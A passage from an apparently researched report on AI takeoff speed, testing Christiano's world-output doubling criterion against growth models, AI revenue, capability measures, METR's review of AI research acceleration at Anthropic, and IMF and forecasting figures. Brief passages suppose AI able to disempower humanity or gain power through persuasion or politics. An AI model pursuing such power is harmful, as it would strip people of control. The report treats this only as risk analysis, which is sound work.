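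The example depends on people's tastes and on which goods improve, and Trammell did not think it a very strong reason to expect slow growth. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), he also took the case for explosive growth seriously. If robots can make everything, including more robots, their number can multiply very quickly, and output would normally multiply with it. If everything is automated, his middle range for the peak growth rate runs from ten times to a trillion times today's. He also gave about a one-in-three chance that some good in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, would permanently hold growth to no more than ten times its current rate.

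Trammell's overall median estimate for peak growth was about ten times today's rate, or roughly 30% a year. At that rate, world output would double in a little over two and a half years. His estimate therefore implies at least an even chance that the one-year doubling in Christiano's criterion never happens.

Trammell's conclusion is less damaging to Christiano's reason for using growth. Trammell tentatively granted that real GDP growth might be a fair proxy for how fast the world feels like it is changing, provided people's spending roughly reflects their attention. That is close to what Christiano wanted growth to show.

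### Regulation and bottlenecks

Even a perfect index cannot record growth that regulation prevents. Dourado (2023), in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, argued that technology was not what held back large parts of the US economy. Land-use rules limit housing. Permits, lawsuits and local opposition delay energy projects. Transport faces legal obstacles such as the ban on supersonic flight over land, and clinical trials have become extremely expensive. AI could transform the media without much resistance, but he put that industry at about 2% of world output.

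Dourado compared AI with computers, the internet and smartphones, which changed daily life while productivity growth remained poor. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) argued that inefficient sectors, many of them run or subsidised by governments, tend to become a larger part of the economy, and he expected them to adopt AI slowly.

Their arguments do not imply that AI's abilities will jump. Verinia (2023), in *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, took Dourado's essay as a reason to doubt Christiano's forecast, since AI might not change the economy much until it could take over the world. A reader replied that abilities could still improve gradually with little effect on output. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* adds that governments that keep AI out of housing or medicine would probably still allow it in AI safety research. If so, people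 could have years of help from powerful AI before it had a visible effect on growth figures, and Christiano's criterion would miss much of what makes a gradual transition useful.

Another commenter on Verinia's post thought regulation would matter much less once the possible gains were large enough. Countries may tolerate costly rules when growth is 2% or 3%, but if some allowed AI to raise growth to 20% or 30%, others would see themselves falling behind and follow. Trammell likewise expected some jurisdiction to let machines work freely eventually, though he thought regulation and slow adoption could still hold growth back for two or three decades.

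Competition between countries makes a permanent global barrier unlikely, but it might not work fast enough for a four-year doubling to come first. If a country with 5% of world output grows by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%, world output grows by only about 4.4%. World growth won't rise much until the large economies follow, and by then AI may be far more capable.

### What a growth model finds

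Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how these forces combine. In the model, spending on chips and research increases effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy and supplies more "digital workers" to do them. Output rises, and part of the increase goes back into AI.

In the model, a single planner chooses investment to maximize the value of the population's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows how much computing power automation will require. Tasks are complements, so the tasks AI cannot do limit how much the others add to output. Adjustment costs also limit how quickly the world can add chips and other capital.

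Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that these bottlenecks slowed growth less than they had expected. With the model's default settings, world output could grow by more than 20% a year once AI had automated 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year required AI to automate about 50–70% of tasks. They then added three drags on growth: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers who never move to other tasks. Growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and explosive around full automation.

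An original calculation shows how partial automation could double output. It combines tasks using a standard formula and the model's default degree of complementarity. If AI supplied unlimited labour for 30% of tasks and the displaced workers moved to the other 70%, the effective supply of labour would rise about 2.5 times. If those workers left the labour force instead, it would rise only about 1.7 times. With enough capital, output could double in the first case but not in the second, though people would still do most tasks in both.

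Growth of 20% a year just meets Christiano's threshold if it lasts four years. At 12%, doubling takes about six years. The criterion therefore depends heavily on how long the economy spends between partial and full automation. Potlogea and Ho used the model for qualitative lessons but did not trust its dates, and they considered its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Its recommended AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 50 times OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project. Adding uncertainty and uncaptured research value reduced initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the real figure.

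The economists Jones and Tonetti found a much slower acceleration in a model they calibrated to the history of automation. Their model also treats tasks as complements, so the remaining human work constrains output even when machines do most tasks. Complementarity alone therefore does not determine how fast growth accelerates, which also depends heavily on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks and how much people invest in it.

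*GATE* leaves out several frictions that could lower or delay growth, such as rules reserving work for lawyers or judges and competing companies that might hold back their products. It doesn't distinguish physical from mental tasks, so AI needs only more computing power to move from office work to plumbing, and a shortage of training data never stops it. Full automation in the model means that AI can do every task, whether or not businesses have adopted it. Slow adoption could keep growth low while AI's abilities continued to improve, and output might then jump late, as sceptics of the criterion expect. Other omissions could raise or speed up growth: AI in the model doesn't accelerate research outside its own field, or rapidly improve its own software without more computing power.

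## Measures proposed instead of world output, and what they show in 2026

Nobody can plot Kokotajlo's five conditions on a chart, so other writers have looked for measures that AI would change sooner than it changes world output. The simplest is autonomous AI's share of economic activity, which Baumann proposed. It would show a small AI sector growing quickly long before that sector noticeably affected world output. But when people and AI make a product together, it is hard to decide how much of it to credit to AI.

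### AI revenue before explosive growth

In a 2023 online discussion, Christiano suggested a related measure, the yearly revenue of general AI systems before AI can double world output every year. He proposed it because the two camps disagreed mainly about AI's impact before growth becomes explosive. This revenue should reach tens of trillions of dollars if takeoff is slow, but only somewhere between about $10 million and $10 trillion if takeoff is fast.

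AI revenue gives evidence earlier than output growth does, because on either view AI has a large effect on total output only near the end. But revenue depends on accounting, since a company that uses its own AI records no sale, so Christiano thought the cost of running the systems might be a more robust measure.

He then calculated how much the evidence should already have shifted people's views. Suppose that under fast takeoff, revenue is equally likely to stop within each of the six tenfold steps from $10 million to $10 trillion. Reaching $1 billion means passing two of those steps, which has a two-thirds chance under fast takeoff. Slow takeoff implies that revenue will get this far, so reaching $1 billion favours slow takeoff by a ratio of 1 to 2/3, or a factor of 3/2. The chance of reaching $100 billion under fast takeoff is only one third, so the factor there is 3.

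Christiano later said one could extend the range to $100 trillion to be more generous to fast takeoff. The last two columns of this table extend his arithmetic and are original to this report.

| Yearly revenue | Share of the range passed | Factor in favour of slow takeoff | Probability of slow takeoff, starting from 50% | Factor if the range extends to $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 1.5 | 60% | 1.4 |
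| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 | 67% | 1.75 |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 | 75% | 2.3 |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 | 86% | 3.5 |

Christiano expected AI revenue of about $1 billion in 2023 and $10 billion two or three years later, if not sooner, but it grew much faster. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales had reached a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. The $100 billion excludes Google and the Chinese developers, but including them would make little difference on a logarithmic scale.

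On Christiano's assumptions, then, the factor of 3 has arrived. But a commenter in the 2023 discussion rejected those assumptions. The commenter expected fast takeoff from a kind of AI that did not exist yet, and thought this belief implied nothing about the revenue of language models, just as conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. The commenter also thought it had long been obvious that ordinary AI could earn more than $1 billion, since translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry and tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s.

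Christiano answered that a forecast of fast takeoff does imply a limit on what weaker AI will do. If weaker systems transform the world before AGI exists, that is a slow takeoff, whatever happens afterwards. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore expect the revenue of weaker systems to stop short of roughly $10 trillion. The commenter could put nearly all the probability on revenue stopping between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, in which case reaching $100 billion would not be evidence either way. Christiano asked what principle would allow an impact of $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

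He is right that the forecast has to exclude something, but the factor of 3 comes entirely from the even spread, which he assumed on his opponents' behalf. He also recognised one consistent way to expect a fast takeoff without predicting anything about current systems, which is to think that AGI might come before weaker AI has time to earn trillions.

Revenue growth raises a further problem for him. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so much of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total.

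At eightfold annual growth, revenue would go from $100 billion to $10 trillion in about 2.2 years. At the 2024 rate, it would take four years. The slower path is more likely to meet Christiano's criterion for slow takeoff. In the simple model that adds AI output to human output, takeoff is fast if AI output grows more than about 3.2-fold a year. Even in the example with strong complementarity, the limit is only 6.6-fold. So the level of revenue is evidence for slow takeoff, but its growth would point to fast takeoff if AI output grew as quickly. Revenue is an imperfect guide to output, though, and few industries can grow eightfold a year for long. Revenue of $100 billion is also less than 0.1% of world output.

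### Measuring what AI could do

In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Davidson measures takeoff by what AI could do rather than what it earns. He defines it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from reorganising their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies as the work requires.

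Davidson had considered counting the years between 5% and 30% growth in GDP, which would be easy to measure, but AI's abilities might explode while bottlenecks delayed the effect on output. The measure he chose is unaffected by slow adoption or by regulators who keep AI out of hospitals. He acknowledges that its 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary, but he thought a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and that AI might already have transformed the economy by 50%. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, because workers earn about half of a $100 trillion economy and AI could do a fifth of their work. The $10 trillion figure is also the top of the range in Christiano's revenue test.

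To estimate the interval, Davidson guessed that training AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective computing power as training AI able to do 20% of them. If human effort alone raised this power about threefold a year, crossing the gap would take eight years. The estimate fell to about five years when he allowed for AI's help with research and for rising investment, and to three when he averaged over many possible values for the inputs. His own median was also three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

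Davidson expected the economy to change more slowly than AI's abilities. He thought that if people kept control of AI, its use would grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95% in about ten years. He also gave about a 15% chance, an estimate he called especially shaky, that AI able to disempower humanity would arrive before AI's economic impact reached $3 trillion a year. That scenario is close to Kokotajlo's main worry.

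His measure has no reliable current value, because the share of tasks AI could do is hard to establish, new tasks keep appearing, and the answer depends on how much the AI may cost. In 2023 he estimated that AI could readily automate under 1% of tasks, reasoning that 1% would be worth about $500 billion a year. Revenue of $100 billion is still well below that, but revenue is weak evidence of what AI could do after a year of determined reorganisation. Todd reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, a figure that includes tasks in which AI only helped.

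Ajeya Cotra prefers to measure progress in physical technology. Her baseline is the average pace over the past 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She then imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and asks how many years of progress at the baseline pace would happen in each calendar year.

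People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would first spend months improving itself, while physical technology hardly changed. It would then produce centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. In a slow takeoff, AI progress could not accelerate so sharply until machines had also automated the physical work of making chips and equipment. Physical technology would therefore speed up earlier and more gradually, though the world would still become unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics of catastrophic risk expect research to speed up only modestly, or to need AI just to maintain its old pace.

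Physical technology is a better guide than GDP to military power. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, one country could impose its will on the rest, even if its citizens' spending had barely changed. Cotra's measure also avoids the problem of price indexes, but someone still has to decide how to weigh a better battery against a better rocket. The measure could also miss an AI that gained power through persuasion or politics, since it might not need new physical technology.

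### Measuring AI research directly

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, uses milestones closer to AI research. They run from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan (2026) reports in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the project estimates 1.5 years between the first and last milestones at full speed. Much of AI research is software engineering, so an Automated Coder would speed up work on its successors before the rest of the economy had adopted it.

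An interval that short would leave little room for Christiano's four-year doubling. Suppose the first one-year doubling starts when AI surpasses the top experts. The Automated Coder would then arrive two and a half years into the preceding four. If output grew at 3% a year until then, it would have to grow at about 51% a year for the remaining 18 months to complete the doubling. Christiano did imagine growth of 50%, but here it would have to begin almost as soon as AI could write all software.

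A company could reach the milestones without the public noticing, so detecting them requires access to internal information. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation of Anthropic between August and October 2026 by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's researchers examined the performance of released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staff, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 people.

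*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.) Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

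Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. World output is a blunt measure, but anyone can look it up without needing a company's permission, as this kind of evidence requires.

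A measure of automated research can still give an earlier warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Researchers have not settled on what to measure. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, complains that AI developers each publish different statistics about how much AI speeds up their research. In his model, AI progress can keep accelerating without more chips or researchers only if both capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) and efficiency (the amount of research AI can do with a given amount of computing power) improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still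 need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli expresses progress in capability and in efficiency as returns on research effort. A return above 1 means that doubling the total effort more than doubles the result. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and progress becomes self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so better data on efficiency would narrow the range of results most. METR's headline figure measures how well models perform, so it does not resolve the uncertainty about efficiency.

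### World output in 2026

None of this acceleration is visible in the world economy. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund's October outlook puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026. Four years at 3.5% would raise output by about 15%, far short of a doubling. The IMF thinks the AI boom is offsetting some of the damage from higher oil and gas prices, so AI does have an effect, but one small enough to be hidden by the effects of a war in the Middle East.

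A four-year doubling could in principle include some of these ordinary years if growth then rose very sharply. An original calculation from the IMF figures shows how sharply:

| The first one-year doubling starts at the beginning of | Growth needed each year from 2027 until then, for a slow takeoff |
|---|---|
| 2031 | 19% |
| 2030 | 25% |
| 2029 | 37% |
| 2028 | more than 80% |

The last row assumes that output grew by about 3% in 2024. Christiano's doubling remains possible if explosive growth is several years away, but if it is only one or two years away, the doubling would need a boom almost as extreme as the explosive growth.

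The Metaculus question *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018) uses Christiano's wording. In April 2025, its 221 forecasters collectively gave slow takeoff a 57% chance, and the figure was the same in late October, with one more forecaster. On a companion Metaculus question, *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), the forecast in September 2025 was 61%.

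These numbers deserve little weight. On a third Metaculus question, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (WilliamKiely, 2020), forecasters gave only a 43% chance that any such doubling would happen before 2050. A slow takeoff requires a four-year doubling, and the question about Christiano's criterion is also due to close in 2050, so a slow takeoff cannot be more likely than the doubling. Different people answered the two questions, and many of those answering the one about Christiano's criterion may have assumed that explosive growth would happen one way or the other. All three forecasts also predate the surge in AI revenue during 2026.

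### Which side the record favours

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that did unusually well on difficult mathematics and programming problems. An online commentator quoted Christiano's criterion and wrote that the world was in the early stages of a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo disagreed, saying that recent progress made superintelligence look closer. He repeated his argument that short timelines make a fast takeoff more likely by Christiano's definition, because they leave weaker systems too little time to double world output.

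Another commenter in that discussion thought the outcome was almost exactly on the boundary between slow and fast takeoff, and used Nvidia's market value as a very rough proxy for the wealth AI was creating. World wealth would complete a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling if Nvidia's value kept doubling or tripling each year, but not if it quadrupled each year. The commenter distrusted the calculation, but its threshold is about the same as that of the simple model of AI and human output.

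Another LessWrong commenter was willing to bet against Christiano at 2:1, if somebody could work out fair terms. If that meant risking two dollars to win one, the bet made sense only for someone who thought Christiano was at least two-thirds likely to be wrong. The commenter thought developers were scaling up AI much faster than it was producing economic value, and expected automated research to widen the gap. They admitted being mildly surprised by how smooth progress had been, but thought the old debate was mostly about what would happen once AI could improve itself. An opponent saw no reason to expect anything dramatic between automating 99.99% of a researcher's work and automating all of it, and guessed that AI was already doing closer to 20% than 1% of the opponent's own work.

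Eight years after Christiano's essay, people still disagreed about whether takeoff had started. One commenter thought it had not, because there had been no doubling and no discernible effect on world output, so it was too early to tell whether takeoff would be slow. Another replied that it had begun in an unexpected form, with AI better than most people at some things and worse at others, and already making programmers and mathematicians more productive. The first commenter answered that Christiano had predicted a world already transformed before the most powerful AI arrived, so anyone who believed that takeoff was under way, or that superintelligence was close, should call it fast.

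That last argument is sound, but it depends on a forecast of when superintelligence will come. Almost everyone expected flat growth in 2026, including Todd, who found that forecasters had underestimated AI in most other respects, so flat growth alone doesn't favour either side. Steady improvement in AI's abilities is evidence of a continuous takeoff, but a continuous takeoff can still be fast. AI revenue supports Christiano's view better, because it shows that systems well short of superintelligence can be very useful. But his view also requires those systems to spread through the whole economy before much better ones replace them, and METR's findings suggest that the better ones are arriving sooner.
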